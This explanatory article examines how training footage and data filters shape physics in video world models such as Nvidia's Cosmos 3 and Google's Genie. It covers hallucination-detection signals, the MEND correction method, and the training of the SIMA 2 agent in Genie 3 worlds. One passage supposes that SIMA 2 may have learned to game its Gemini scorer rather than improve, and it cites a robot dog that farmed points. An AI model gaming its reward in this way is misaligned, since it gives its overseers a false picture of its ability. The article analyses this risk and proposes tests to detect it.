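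None of the filters Nvidia names checks playback speed, though one of the roughly 100 defect labels in Cosmos 3 might. Cosmos 3 does receive timing information. Nvidia spaces the frames of a 16-frames-per-second video further apart on the model's internal time axis than those of a 30-frames-per-second video, so that equal durations take up equal space. But Nvidia calculates this spacing from the file's frame rate, so a fall in slow motion gets the same timing as one at normal speed if both files have the same frame rate.

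### Games, cartoons and duplicates

For the first two versions of Cosmos, Nvidia excluded video games, animation and abstract patterns because their motion can be unrealistic. A household model therefore doesn't learn from Minecraft that blocks stay in mid-air. The filter might also discard real events that look impossible, such as a feather and a hammer falling together in a vacuum, if the classifier mistakes them for visual effects.

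In mid-training, Nvidia reintroduced simulated scenes by training Cosmos 3 on clips it had produced in simulators, showing collisions, liquids, robots, traffic, people and warehouses. These clips supply rare situations, such as a forklift approaching a worker, without endangering anyone. However, if a simulator uses the wrong friction, Cosmos can learn it, and a developer who trains a robot in a world Cosmos generates may not know that the pattern came from a simulator.

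Nvidia removed near-duplicates so that the model would be less likely to memorize particular clips. For the first Cosmos, Nvidia described each clip with a list of numbers called an embedding and sorted the clips into 10,000 groups with similar embeddings. It then compared the clips within each group and kept the highest-resolution version of each set of near-duplicates. This removed about 30 percent of the training data. For Cosmos 3, Nvidia used 20,000 groups.

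Removing duplicates stops a viral clip with a thousand copies from counting a thousand times. But two videos can look alike and end differently. If someone films 20 attempts to pick up the same glass, the successes and failures may have nearly identical embeddings, and deduplication could keep only one clip, regardless of its outcome. Xu and colleagues used such pairs of successes and failures to help teach a model when an action fails. It would be easy to check whether Nvidia's threshold removes these pairs by using recordings whose outcomes are known.

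### One set of embeddings for three decisions

In the first Cosmos, the text filter, the classifier for video types and the search for duplicates all used the same embeddings. If those embeddings barely distinguish a slow fall from a normal one, none of the three steps will reliably separate the two.

Nvidia also used models to produce labels. To create training examples for the video-type classifier, it had a vision-language model categorize each clip from eight frames. Another model wrote one caption for every 256 frames of video, also from eight frames. At 24 frames per second, those eight frames are about 1.3 seconds apart. A ball dropped from 2 meters lands in 0.64 seconds, so the whole fall could take place between two of them.

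The captions for Cosmos 3 follow a fixed form with entries for lighting, camera work, interactions between objects and physical changes. According to the paper *Cosmos 3*, the form made captions much more complete in Nvidia's own test without making them less accurate. The form helps with things that someone thought to include in it.

### Tracing motion back to training clips

Filters rely on assumptions about which clips are useful. Wu, Paschalidou and colleagues (2026), in *Motion Attribution for Video Generation*, tried to calculate which clips affect a particular kind of motion. Their method, Motive, works as follows:

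1. Choose a query, which is a video of the motion in question, such as a rolling ball.
2. Calculate its gradient, the direction in which training on this video would push the model's parameters.
3. Calculate the gradient of every training clip in the same way.
4. Compare the directions:

influence = cosine of the angle between the query's gradient and the clip's gradient.

A value near 1 means training on the clip changes the model in almost the same direction as training on the query, while a negative value means it changes the model in an opposing direction.

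On its own, this would also favor clips that share the query's background. Motive therefore uses a tracking program to measure how far each point in the picture moves between frames, rescales the result to between 0 and 1, and uses it as a weight:

motion error = average of (movement at a point × squared prediction error at that point).

A still wall then contributes almost nothing to the gradient. The team also corrected for clip length, because longer clips otherwise ranked higher whatever they showed.

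A gradient for the smallest model has 1.4 billion numbers, so the researchers compressed it to 512. They also calculated it at a single noise level instead of averaging over many. Rankings from the compressed gradients correlated at 0.75 with those from the full ones, and rankings from one noise level correlated at 0.66 with those from ten. The scores are therefore better suited to choosing a group of clips than to identifying a single clip as the cause of a problem.

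Wu and colleagues generated 50 queries with Google's Veo 3, covering ten kinds of motion such as bouncing, rolling and free fall. They ranked 10,000 clips from public collections, selected the 10% with the most influence across the queries, and fine-tuned existing generators on them. The table shows a benchmark score for the amount of movement in the resulting videos.

| Clips used for further training | Wan2.1 1.3B | Wan2.2 5B |
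|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6 | 42.0 |
| All | 42.0 | 45.3 |
| A random tenth | 41.3 | 41.6 |
| The tenth with the most movement | 40.1 | 44.9 |
| The most influential tenth, without motion weights | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| The most influential tenth, with motion weights | 47.6 | 48.3 |

In side-by-side comparisons, 17 people preferred the motion of the model trained on the selected clips to that of the original model 74.1 percent of the time. They preferred it to that of the model trained on all the clips 53.1 percent of the time, with 14.8 percent ties.

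The selected clips contained only 4.3 percent more movement on average than the least influential tenth. Choosing clips for their movement alone also worked less well, which suggests that a motion filter like Nvidia's is a poor guide to what a model learns from a clip. Low-ranked examples included cartoons and clips in which only the camera moved. The cartoons' low ranking gives some support to excluding animation.

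The experiment doesn't show that the motion became more accurate. The score for smoothness stayed within 0.1 points for both Wan models, and the researchers didn't time any falls. The queries may have favored slow motion. Veo 3's balls fell far too slowly in the ball-drop test, and one of the published prompts asks for a balloon bursting in "high-speed slow motion". The researchers checked the queries for plausibility, but a slow fall can look plausible, so a clip of a real ball falling at normal speed might rank below a slow-motion replay.

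To trace slow falls back to training clips, a developer could use the model's own faulty videos as queries, which Wu and colleagues propose as future work. The developer could then retrain the model without the highest-ranking clips and check whether the balls fall faster. If they do, those clips contributed to the fault, which a high influence score alone can't establish.

### What an audit of the footage can miss

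Published category shares don't show which properties occur together. Suppose that in each of two video collections, 20 percent of the clips show falling objects and 10 percent are in slow motion. If the first collection spreads slow motion evenly over all subjects, one in ten of its clips of falling objects is in slow motion. If every slow-motion clip in the second shows a falling object, half of its clips of falling objects are in slow motion. A developer would publish the same two percentages for both collections, but a robot learning to catch would practice in very different worlds depending on which one the world model was trained on.

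The action recordings for Cosmos 3 total 61,300 hours, and robots account for 8.7 percent. Within the robot category, 82 percent of the hours come from AgiBot's machines, so patterns specific to that company's recordings could look like general facts about robots. Nvidia says it included failed attempts, which should reduce success bias, but its description of the robot data doesn't give their share. In the test on real robot recordings described earlier, Cosmos 3 Nano still got most outcomes wrong over full episodes.

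An outside team could not run Motive on Cosmos's pre-training, because the method needs both the weights and the clips. Nvidia has released weights, code and the simulated clips, but the web footage isn't among the releases it lists. Even Nvidia would need a lot of computing time. Calculating the gradients of 10,000 clips took about 150 hours on one A100 graphics processor. At that rate, the 347.7 million clips in Cosmos 3's pre-training would take 5.2 million hours, or about seven months on 1,024 processors. That estimate is for a generator with 1.3 billion parameters, but the smallest Cosmos 3 model released with the report has 16 billion. It would be more realistic for Nvidia to run Motive on a sample of the clips.

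Small collections are easier to describe fully, as Dreamer 4's developers did with their recordings of a single game. DreamDojo's developers also list the sources of their human video, but their model inherited what Cosmos-Predict2.5 had learned from 200 million clips. A complete account of DreamDojo's footage has to include those clips too.

Even complete access to the footage wouldn't reveal errors that the model itself adds, such as two balls falling under different gravity in the same picture. To study patterns that do come from the footage, Nvidia could start with the search engine it built for the first Cosmos, which finds training clips by text or by example. A team could use it to collect several hundred clips of falling objects, have people judge the speed and outcome of each fall, and count how often each speed occurs with each outcome.

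## Warning signals inside the world model

Checking the footage behind a model like Cosmos would mean examining hundreds of millions of clips, which most developers who build on the model don't have. An easier check would be to measure an internal signal that rises when the running model's prediction is likely to be wrong. Hansen and Wang (2026) propose three such signals in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They argue that hallucination occurs mainly where the training data are sparse, so developers can predict it from the signals and prevent it by changing the data.

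### A dataset with live simulators

Testing this claim requires knowing what the model has seen and what would really have happened. Hansen and Wang therefore built MMBench2, a collection of 65,600 recordings (427 hours of video) covering 210 simulated tasks, including robot arms, walking bodies, mazes and Atari games. Every recording has a log of actions and rewards, and every task has a simulator that can supply the true outcome of an action. Hansen and Wang trained on 200 tasks and held back the other 10.

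The recordings include expert behavior, random moves, expert runs with some actions reversed or dropped, stretches with no action, and 1,400 sessions by people at a keyboard. The amount of video varies widely by task. The 20 largest tasks account for 26 percent of the frames, and the 20 smallest account for 0.7 percent.

The world model follows Dreamer 4's design and has 350 million parameters, about 100 million of them in the tokenizer. It was trained only on MMBench2, so the experiment can't show how the signals respond to regularities inherited from web video.

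### Three kinds of failure

The tokenizer can get a scene wrong before any prediction begins. Given a maze with an unfamiliar layout, it may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. The whole rollout then takes place in the wrong maze. Hansen and Wang call this perceptual hallucination.

In action marginalization, the dynamics model generates a plausible future that hardly depends on the action. To detect this, the researchers shuffle the actions among clips and calculate

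action ratio = prediction error with shuffled actions / prediction error with the recorded actions.

They count the actions as ignored if the ratio is below 1.1.

Scene divergence is an impossible event during a rollout, such as a ball in the game Pong jumping back into play after it has left the field. The researchers label a rollout divergent if it matches the true video no better than a still picture of the last frame the model was given. This label can also apply to rollouts that show nothing impossible, because when almost nothing in a scene moves, a slightly blurred rollout can match the true video less closely than the still picture does.

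### The three signals, step by step

None of the signals needs the true outcome or any extra training.

The first, the round-trip residual, tests whether a predicted frame survives compression:

1. The dynamics model predicts a code ẑ for the next frame.
2. The decoder turns the code into a picture.
3. The encoder turns the picture back into a code.
4. The residual is the distance between the two codes:

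u_r = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖.

The code for an ordinary scene should come back almost unchanged, while the code for a scene the tokenizer can't draw properly should come back different. After the correction for movement described below, the residual averaged 3.86 on the 10 unseen tasks and 1.33 on 10 familiar ones. The average was higher on the unseen tasks even though one might expect the signal to miss the redrawn maze, since a familiar maze survives the round trip even if it's the wrong one.

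The second signal, flow instability, comes from the passes in which the model removes noise from a new frame. At each pass *k* of *K*, it makes a new estimate x̂ₖ of the clean code. The signal measures how much that estimate still changes in the second half of the passes:

u_f = average of ‖x̂ₖ − x̂ₖ₋₁‖ over the passes with k > K/2.

If the history and the action determine the next frame clearly, the estimate settles early. Otherwise it keeps changing.

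For the third signal, the model predicts the same frame *N* times from the same history and action, each time starting from different random noise. The number that produces the noise is called a seed. The signal is the variance between the resulting codes:

u_s = average of ‖ẑᵢ − mean of all ẑ‖² over the N seeds.

Hansen and Wang interpret this variance as the model's lack of knowledge. It can also reflect real randomness, since a model that correctly models a coin toss will show heads with some seeds and tails with others.

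### Correcting for movement

All three signals rise when a lot is moving, even if the prediction is good. Hansen and Wang therefore divide each by *m*, the typical change in the code from one frame to the next:

u_norm = u / m.

Suppose a fast arcade game and a nearly still room both have a signal of 6. If *m* is 3 in the game and 0.5 in the room, the corrected values are 2 and 12, so the room's prediction is more suspicious.

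The researchers tested the corrected signals on about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames. Each signal had a correlation of about −0.80 with the rollout's advantage over the still picture, so higher signals went with worse rollouts. The table gives AUROC values, where 0.5 is chance, for how well different measures identified the two failures that Hansen and Wang labeled automatically.

| Measure | Actions ignored | Scene divergent |
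|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual, corrected | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability, corrected | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Seed variance, corrected | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Flow instability, uncorrected | 0.752 | 0.854 |
| Movement *m* alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to the nearest training examples | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of frames for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

Movement alone identified divergence about as well as the signals did. This may result from the label, since a still picture is hardest to beat where little moves. Dividing by *m* also raises the signals in those scenes, so some of their success may come from stillness rather than uncertainty. The signals have a clearer advantage in detecting ignored actions.

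Hansen and Wang see the agreement between three different signals as evidence that they measure something real. However, the signals aren't independent, because they come from one model trained on one dataset and are all divided by the same *m*. The AUROC values also compare whole tasks. A developer training a robot in a single kitchen would have the harder problem of identifying which moments of a rollout to distrust.

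### Rebalancing the data

If sparse data are the cause, training the model more on the underrepresented tasks should reduce the failures. Hansen and Wang trained the model further on clips chosen so that every task appeared equally often, regardless of its share of the frames. They call this coverage-aware training.

Using the balanced data for both the tokenizer and the dynamics model raised the rollouts' advantage over a still picture by 0.88 decibels and the action ratio by 0.29, compared with the original model. Some of this gain could come from the additional training. A fairer comparison is with a version that used the balanced data for the tokenizer but the usual mix for the dynamics model. That version gained 0.42 decibels and 0.02 in the action ratio, so balancing the dynamics model's data made it respond more to actions.

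The researchers then adapted the model to the 10 unseen tasks with 50 "real" trajectories per task, recorded in the simulators rather than on physical robots. In one version, the world model's residual guided the collection. A planner generated rollouts for many action sequences, chose the sequence with the highest residual, and ran it in the simulator. This recorded situations that the model predicted badly.

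To measure the benefit, the researchers had a planner use each adapted model to choose actions in the simulators. A planner that moved at random scored 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Added recordings | Rollout advantage over a still picture | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.52 dB | 0.276 |
| No actions | +0.66 dB | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.66 dB | 0.228 |
| Guided by the residual | +3.00 dB | 0.325 |
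| Expert behavior | +2.84 dB | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.89 dB | 0.362 |
| All of these | +4.02 dB | 0.390 |

The residual-guided recordings needed no expert and brought the task score to about 90 percent of that reached with expert or human recordings. Each score averages only three episodes per task, so small differences mean little.

Adding recordings with no actions or random actions made the generated video much better, but the planner did worse than with no new data. One possible reason is that these recordings rarely show the situations that matter for the task. Another is that the planner starts its search from a policy that imitates recorded actions, and if that policy also learned from recordings in which nobody acts, it would have started the search from poor actions.

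Most of the improvement in the pictures required retraining the tokenizer. When the researchers retrained only the dynamics model on random actions, the rollouts stayed 11.29 decibels worse than a still picture. A ready-made tokenizer from the video generator Wan 2.1 rebuilt frames from the unseen tasks almost as well as Hansen and Wang's retrained one. Broad pretraining can therefore prevent the redrawn maze. This result supports the argument about coverage, at least for appearance.

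### MEND: finding the bad patch

Hansen and Wang's signals assign one number to a whole prediction. In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) locate the suspicious part of the scene and try to correct it. They used existing world models for two simple navigation environments, Wall and PointMaze. These models describe a scene with 196 codes, one for each patch of the picture.

MEND adds a second, smaller network, which learns what normally follows a given scene:

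1. Take a real scene *z* and the real scene that came next, *z′*.
2. Add random noise ε of strength σ to *z′*.
3. Train the network to output −ε/σ, which points from the noisy scene back toward the real one.

Afterward, the network examines a prediction ẑ made by the world model. Its output *s* is an arrow for each patch, pointing toward a more plausible next scene. The squared length of all the arrows together measures how suspicious the prediction is, and the longest individual arrows show where the trouble lies. The correction moves the prediction along the arrows in small steps, each based on

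corrected prediction = ẑ + σ² × s.

The method needs no labels marking predictions as right or wrong, but it does need real transitions. The researchers used about 500 recordings. In the test, they counted a prediction as wrong if its error was above the median.

| Result | Wall | PointMaze |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting wrong predictions (AUROC, chance 0.50) | 0.801 | 0.691 |
| Locating wrong patches (average precision, chance 0.50) | 0.712 | 0.874 |
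| Change in error after correction | −6.4% | −3.0% |
| Predictions improved | 98.5% | 99.5% |

The correction improves nearly every prediction, but only slightly. In longer rollouts on Wall, correcting every step reduced the error by 8.2 percent at the first step and 3.5 percent at the ninth. Alrasheed and colleagues present this part as showing that correction is feasible, and didn't test whether it helps an agent.

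The gain is limited because the arrows only correct scenes that don't look real. If an agent has moved partly into a wall, the arrows can push it out, because no real scene looks like that. If the model shows the agent in the wrong corridor, the scene is possible, so the arrows have nothing to correct. The main version of MEND doesn't use the action. A separate test of whether the action matched the predicted change did no better than chance.

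MEND would probably not detect a missed grasp shown as a success, for the same reason. A gripper holding a piece of fruit looks normal, and a better grasp could have produced it from the same starting picture.

### When every seed makes the same mistake

A model can also be wrong about something it has seen thousands of times. The following example is invented, and its conclusion is inferred from how the signals work, not from an experiment.

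Suppose every clip of a dropped ball in the footage runs at half speed. A real ball takes 0.45 seconds to fall one meter, but in the clips it takes 0.90. The footage contains very few drops of crumpled foil, so the model has little idea how long those take. Five seeds give these times in seconds:

| Object | Five predictions | Average | Spread (standard deviation) | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
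| Ball | 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.014 | 0.45 |
| Foil | 0.25, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.141 | 0.45 |

Predictions for the foil vary ten times as much across seeds as those for the ball, but their average is right. The ball predictions are consistent across seeds, but all of them are late. A developer who trusted the seed variance would accept the ball predictions and distrust the foil predictions.

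The other two signals would probably stay low for the ball as well. Each frame shows an ordinary ball in mid-air, which the tokenizer can rebuild easily. The footage also leaves little doubt about the next frame, so the denoiser's estimate should settle quickly. MEND wouldn't help if its second network had learned from the same slow clips.

The signals might catch a mixture of speeds. If a share *p* of the clips is slow and the model reproduces that share, then

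average delay = 0.45 × p,

spread between seeds = 0.45 × √(p(1 − p)).

When half the clips are slow, the average delay is 0.23 seconds and the spread is also 0.23 seconds. When 95 percent are slow, the average delay rises to 0.43 seconds, but the spread falls to 0.10 seconds. The spread is the warning signal, and it disappears as the share of slow clips approaches 100 percent.

Training several copies of the model wouldn't solve this if they all learned from the same clips. *Robust Modeling of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Ensemble Averaged Learning* (2022) reports that, in an experiment with learned models of physical systems, averaging 50 separately trained networks reduced the variance of their predictions to about one fiftieth but left the bias unchanged.

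Hansen and Wang's experiment was unlikely to reveal this weakness because their recordings came from the same simulators that supplied the correct answers, so whatever was common in the footage was also true. A direct test could use their dataset, slowing down all the recordings of one task, retraining the model, and checking whether the signals rise when its predictions depart from the live simulator. Training the original model took about 38 days on one H100 graphics processor, or roughly five days on eight.

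### Evidence from repeated runs

Other studies have found that runs with different seeds can produce the same wrong answer. For example, when Veo 3 repeatedly generated videos of a ball dropping from the same starting picture, the results were wrong by nearly the same amount.

*StrideWorld* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that let a user move a camera through a generated scene. It measured how far each command initially moved the camera and used those distances to predict where a longer route should end. Each model generated 240 routes with each of three seeds. For the 13 models with enough completed routes, the typical distance between the actual and predicted endpoints was 1.8 to 3.7 times the spread between seeds.

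The errors also tended to point the same way. Depending on the model, the errors with the second and third seeds both lay within 45 degrees of the error with the first in 42 to 86 percent of routes. If the directions were random, this would happen in about 6 percent of routes.

Still, models whose seeds disagreed more tended to have larger errors, much as Hansen and Wang would predict. The seed spread could help rank the models, but it was too small to serve as an estimate of their error.

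The study doesn't show why the errors repeat. Long routes that combine several commands may be rare in the training footage. If so, seeds can agree even where coverage is poor. Further training on 112 rendered clips with exact camera paths reduced the share of routes on which the camera stalled from 72.0 to 11.2 percent in one model and from 57.9 to 23.1 percent in another. Better data therefore fixed much of the problem, whether or not disagreement between seeds had revealed it.

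*DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with real traffic. It gave each model the start of 200 driving recordings, had it generate 16 futures per recording, and measured quantities such as the distance to the car ahead. If a model's futures follow the real odds, the real outcome is one more draw from the same distribution, so it should be the lowest or highest of the 17 values in 2/17 of cases, or 11.8 percent.

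In fact, the real outcome lay outside all 16 generated ones in 28 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the model. In one recording, the car ahead braked, but it didn't brake in any of the 16 futures from a model called Orbis 2. The researchers also calculated

spread ratio = average distance between two generated futures / average distance from a generated future to the real one.

A well-calibrated model would have a ratio of 1. The measured values ranged from 0.36 to 0.79, so the generated futures were closer to each other than to reality.

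Some models, including Nvidia's Cosmos3-Nano, produced predictions that were roughly centered on the real outcomes but covered too narrow a range. Other models' predictions were shifted to one side. For instance, Epona and DrivingWorld placed the car ahead too far away, while Wan2.1-VACE and Vista placed it too close. A developer could widen a range that is always too narrow, but couldn't learn from the seeds alone which way a model is shifted.

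Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found that disagreement between several models ranked their errors well near the training data but much less well further away, where Hansen and Wang's argument most depends on it. However, disagreement measures built into the tested models remained useful on unfamiliar data, so this limit doesn't apply to every disagreement measure.

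### Is hallucination a coverage problem?

The evidence differs for the two parts of Hansen and Wang's claim. Their rebalancing experiment and the repaired camera routes support the first part, the idea that better data can prevent many hallucinations. These could include the slowly falling ball, since a developer could add clips of falls at the right speed. In that sense, the model lacks coverage of normal falls.

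The idea that signals inside the model can predict hallucinations is weaker. Those signals can reflect only what is rare in the model's training footage, and the slow ball is well covered there. Even in Hansen and Wang's own data, the number of frames for a task hardly predicted failure. Frame count is a crude measure of coverage, since a swinging pendulum needs fewer examples than an Atari game, and the distance to the nearest training examples predicted failure better. Still, the weak result for frame counts means that counting clips can't replace testing the predictions.

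The blind spot could also affect training methods such as *HaWMPO*, which rely on a hallucination detector. If the detector responds only to rare situations, it will keep an agent away from the foil but let it practice with the slow ball. This would help against exploits in unfamiliar situations but could reinforce a habit inherited from the footage.

### What an outside reference adds

*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026), which concerns agents that carry out research, describes the general problem by dividing a world model's error into two parts:

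error = bias + noise,

bias = average prediction − true value.

Repeating a prediction shows its noise but not its bias, which can't be calculated without the true value. The method therefore runs a small share of cases for real and uses the results to correct the rest. In the ball example, one real drop would expose a delay of 0.45 seconds, because predictions from different seeds vary by only about 0.01 seconds.

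The reference doesn't always require a new experiment. Researchers can compare a generated falling ball with the law of gravity, and a driving model's output with ordinary recordings. For robots, they can use paired real executions of successful and failed actions. Liu and colleagues passed the real videos through each model's tokenizer before measuring them, so that compression alone wouldn't make the real and generated videos look different.

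The comparison has to measure the quantity that matters to the task, because a general measure of similarity can miss errors in it. Vakalis tested three versions of a world model on a simulated running cheetah by applying the same short actions in the model and in the simulator. The overall change in the model's internal description was close to the right one, but its prediction of how the actions would affect the cheetah's speed was less accurate than assuming no effect.

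The checks also differ in the access they require:

| Check | What a tester needs | Likely result for a common, consistent error |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | Predicted codes, encoder and decoder | Low if each frame looks ordinary |
| Flow instability | The denoiser's intermediate estimates | Low if the footage leaves no doubt |
| Seed variance | Predicted codes, or only repeated videos if the tester measures those | Low if every seed makes the same error |
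| MEND | Predicted codes and real transitions | Low if those transitions share the error |
| Comparison with a real outcome | Generated video and a known outcome | High |

Computing the residual or the flow instability requires the model's weights or an interface that exposes its internal calculations. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) trains a video model to estimate its confidence in each small part of a frame, which also requires access to the model. Outsiders can estimate seed variance from finished videos if the service lets them run the same starting picture and actions several times. *How Confident are Video Models?* (2025) offers another uncertainty estimate for closed models, based on text prompts. Comparing a video with a real outcome requires even less access, since a tester can generate a single video of a falling ball and time the fall.

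## Genie 3 and SIMA 2: a training world with undisclosed footage

Google DeepMind has trained an agent, SIMA 2, in worlds generated by Genie 3, part of its Genie family of interactive world models. Nvidia published the filters and subject mix for Cosmos, but the Genie 2 and Genie 3 announcements don't include comparable information, so an outside audit has to start from the generated worlds. Outsiders get little from Genie besides finished video, though a single video is enough to time a falling ball.

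### What Google has published about Genie

*Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, December 2024) presented a model that turns one picture into a 3D world with keyboard and mouse controls. The model predicts frames much as Dreamer 4 does. Its worlds stay consistent for up to a minute, though most published examples last 10 to 20 seconds.

The announcement says only that Genie 2 learned from a "large-scale video dataset", and Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 2 can generate interactive 3D worlds* (2024) also noted the lack of detail. The announcement doesn't say whether the videos came with the players' recorded keystrokes or whether the model had to infer the actions, as the first Genie did.

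Genie 3 followed in August 2025. According to *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025), the model generates worlds from a text prompt and runs in real time at 24 frames per second. Its worlds stay largely consistent for a few minutes, and it retains details that have left the view for up to a minute. Users can also type in events, such as a change of weather. The stated limits include a small range of actions for agents and unreliable interaction between several characters. The post doesn't mention the training video. Google's page on the public version, *Project Genie*, warns that generated worlds may not follow real-world physics.

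Google showed Genie 4 to selected testers in October 2026 and opened it to some paying subscribers in November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). It adds sound and lets users edit a world while exploring it. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* says scenery stays consistent for up to two minutes, while Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026) cites Google's model page for about one minute of continuous control. Objects can still drift out of place in long sessions. About the footage, The Indian Express reports only that the data closely reflect the physical world, without saying where the clips came from.

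Genie 4 has a second possible source of hidden regularities. NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4* (2026) quotes DeepMind as saying that Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, "monitors and steers the scene" between the user's inputs. In agent mode, according to Mynavi News, a version of Gemini breaks a goal into steps and checks the generated video to see whether each step succeeded. Genie 3, by contrast, received no information about the agent's goal. If a model with access to the goal also steers the scene, the agent could succeed too easily. A developer could test this hypothesis by giving Gemini a false goal and checking whether the agent's success rate changes.

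### SIMA 2 in Genie's worlds

SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini that plays 3D games. It sees only the screen and outputs keyboard and mouse commands. It learned to play from recordings of people playing and from reinforcement learning in games. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) first put it into photorealistic Genie 3 streets and landscapes without training it there. It found its way to places named in the instructions, but the team published only examples and no success rate.

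The team considers this a proof of concept that skills from games carry over to more realistic places. Google hasn't said whether Genie 3 learned partly from game footage. If it did, its worlds could behave like games even when they look like photographs, and the step from games to these worlds may be smaller than it looks.

The team then trained SIMA 2 in Genie 3:

1. It divided the worlds into urban ones for training and natural ones for testing. Most tasks involved navigation, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store or walking to a red mushroom.
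2. SIMA 2 attempted the urban tasks.
3. Gemini watched a video of each attempt and gave it a score from 0 to 100, based partly on whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counted as success.
4. SIMA 2 trained on its own scored attempts.

Gemini has to judge from the video because no game engine runs behind a Genie world, as a developer explains in Google's *Ask a Techspert*. No file records where the mushroom is. The team adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores matched human preferences on a small set of attempts.

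Scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more. SIMA 2 also improved on most of the natural tasks, which it had not trained on. The SIMA Team doesn't say how many worlds it used and describes the work as preliminary.

### Three explanations for the same improvement

SIMA 2's results in the natural worlds show that it didn't just memorize city streets. But Genie 3 generated both the natural and urban worlds, and Gemini scored the agent in both. SIMA 2 may have become better at navigating. It may also have adapted to regularities in Genie 3's output, or learned to produce videos that Gemini scores highly, much as the robot dog collected points by repeatedly approaching a cube.

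The following invented scores show how further tests could separate these explanations. Each column assumes that only one of them is true.

| Test | Before training | After: better navigation | After: adapted to Genie | After: adapted to the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Genie worlds, Gemini scores | 40 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Natural Genie worlds, people score | 40 | 65 | 65 | 40 |
| Worlds from another source, people score | 40 | 65 | 40 | 40 |

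The published test corresponds to the first row, where all three explanations predict the same result. More than one of them could contribute to the improvement, and the size of the gain in each row would help show how much each contributes.

The team also used the same method in ASKA, a Viking survival game, where SIMA 2 practiced with tasks and scores from Gemini. They then ran a more independent check by giving it instructions for working through the game's sequence of tools and buildings. It got much further than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour. The game's own rules determine whether a shelter gets built, so lenient scoring can't explain that result.

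The team reports no test outside Genie 3 after the Genie training. It had suitable tests, since it had kept ASKA and 50 kinds of Minecraft task out of SIMA 2's original training. Running these before and after the Genie training would cover part of the third row. But Minecraft would be a poor choice for detecting habits that Genie might have picked up from games, because Minecraft could have the same ones. Detecting those would require a robot or a simulator that doesn't follow game conventions.

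### Conventions from games and films

The best-documented regularity in Genie 3 is the slow pendulum in *GAUGE*. Since a pendulum's period is proportional to 1/√g, a swing of 1.90 seconds instead of 1.06 corresponds to an apparent gravity of

9.81 × (1.06 / 1.90)² ≈ 3.1 meters per second squared.

As with the slow falls in other generators, the cause is unknown.

Some examples also resemble game conventions. The Genie 2 announcement shows explosive barrels that a player can shoot, a standard prop in action games, and Engadget calls some of the model's physics effects "very gamey". In one published outtake, a ghost appears in a garden while the player does nothing. In another, a character does parkour instead of snowboarding. TechTalks' *Why generative world models aren’t ready for real-world applications* mentions people in Genie 3 who appear to walk backward. None of these examples comes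 with evidence of its cause. The ghost might reflect games in which something attacks an idle player, or it might be a random error.

Other conventions could matter more to an agent, but the following effects are hypotheses.

**The camera follows the player.** Many games keep the character in the middle of the picture and swing the camera around walls. Genie can produce this view: one Genie 2 prompt asks for a camera "directly behind the player", and 9to5Google reports that Project Genie users can choose a first-person or third-person view. If the camera also tends to turn toward whatever matters next, an agent could learn to keep walking until its target comes into view, whereas a robot with a fixed camera would have to look around for itself.

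**Objects react only when the player comes close.** Game designers often start an event when the player reaches a certain spot, and players tend to record themselves walking up to things. A generated car might therefore stay parked until the agent is beside it. A delivery robot that learned this pattern would pay too little attention to distant cars.

**The target is usually nearby.** Films and games seldom show a long search that finds nothing. SIMA 2's training method could add to this pattern because, in its full form, Gemini proposes tasks that the agent can probably achieve from where it is. An agent trained this way might never learn to report that an object isn't there.

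**The scene changes while the agent looks away.** This would come from the model's limited memory, not from the footage. Suppose Genie redraws a forgotten clearing each time the agent returns, with a 10 percent chance of including a red mushroom. The chance of seeing at least one in ten visits is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. An agent could learn to leave and come back until a mushroom appears, which wouldn't work in a real forest.

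### What an outsider can check by playing

Each of these suspicions leads to a test that requires only a keyboard and a screen recorder.

To check the speed of motion, a tester can start from a picture of two pendulums, one four times as long as the other. Their periods should satisfy

T₁ / T₂ = √(L₁ / L₂),

so the longer one should take twice as long per swing. Like the two-ball test, this would miss a world that is uniformly slow. A pendulum of known length can detect uniform slowness, since one that is a meter long should take 2.0 seconds per swing.

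Control delays, which Google lists among Genie 3's weaknesses, could distort a test of walking speed. If the character passes a row of evenly spaced posts, then

time to reach post *n* = delay + *n* × (spacing / speed).

The delay affects the time to the first post but not the intervals between posts. If those intervals vary, the speed or the spacing is inconsistent.

To test whether objects wait for the player, the tester can watch something that shouldn't respond to a pedestrian, such as a traffic light on a fixed timer. The character walks toward the light in 20 sessions and watches it from a distance for the same length of time in another 20. If the light changes in 15 of the first group and 4 of the second, the difference is unlikely to be chance. Sessions without any input would show whether the ghost was a one-off. But even if nothing strange happens in 300 one-minute sessions (five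 hours), the true rate could still be about 1 percent.

Repeating the same actions from the same picture helps separate regularities from noise. For example, the character can turn in a full circle or walk ten steps forward and ten steps back. If the character ends up too far left every time, an agent could learn to rely on that error.

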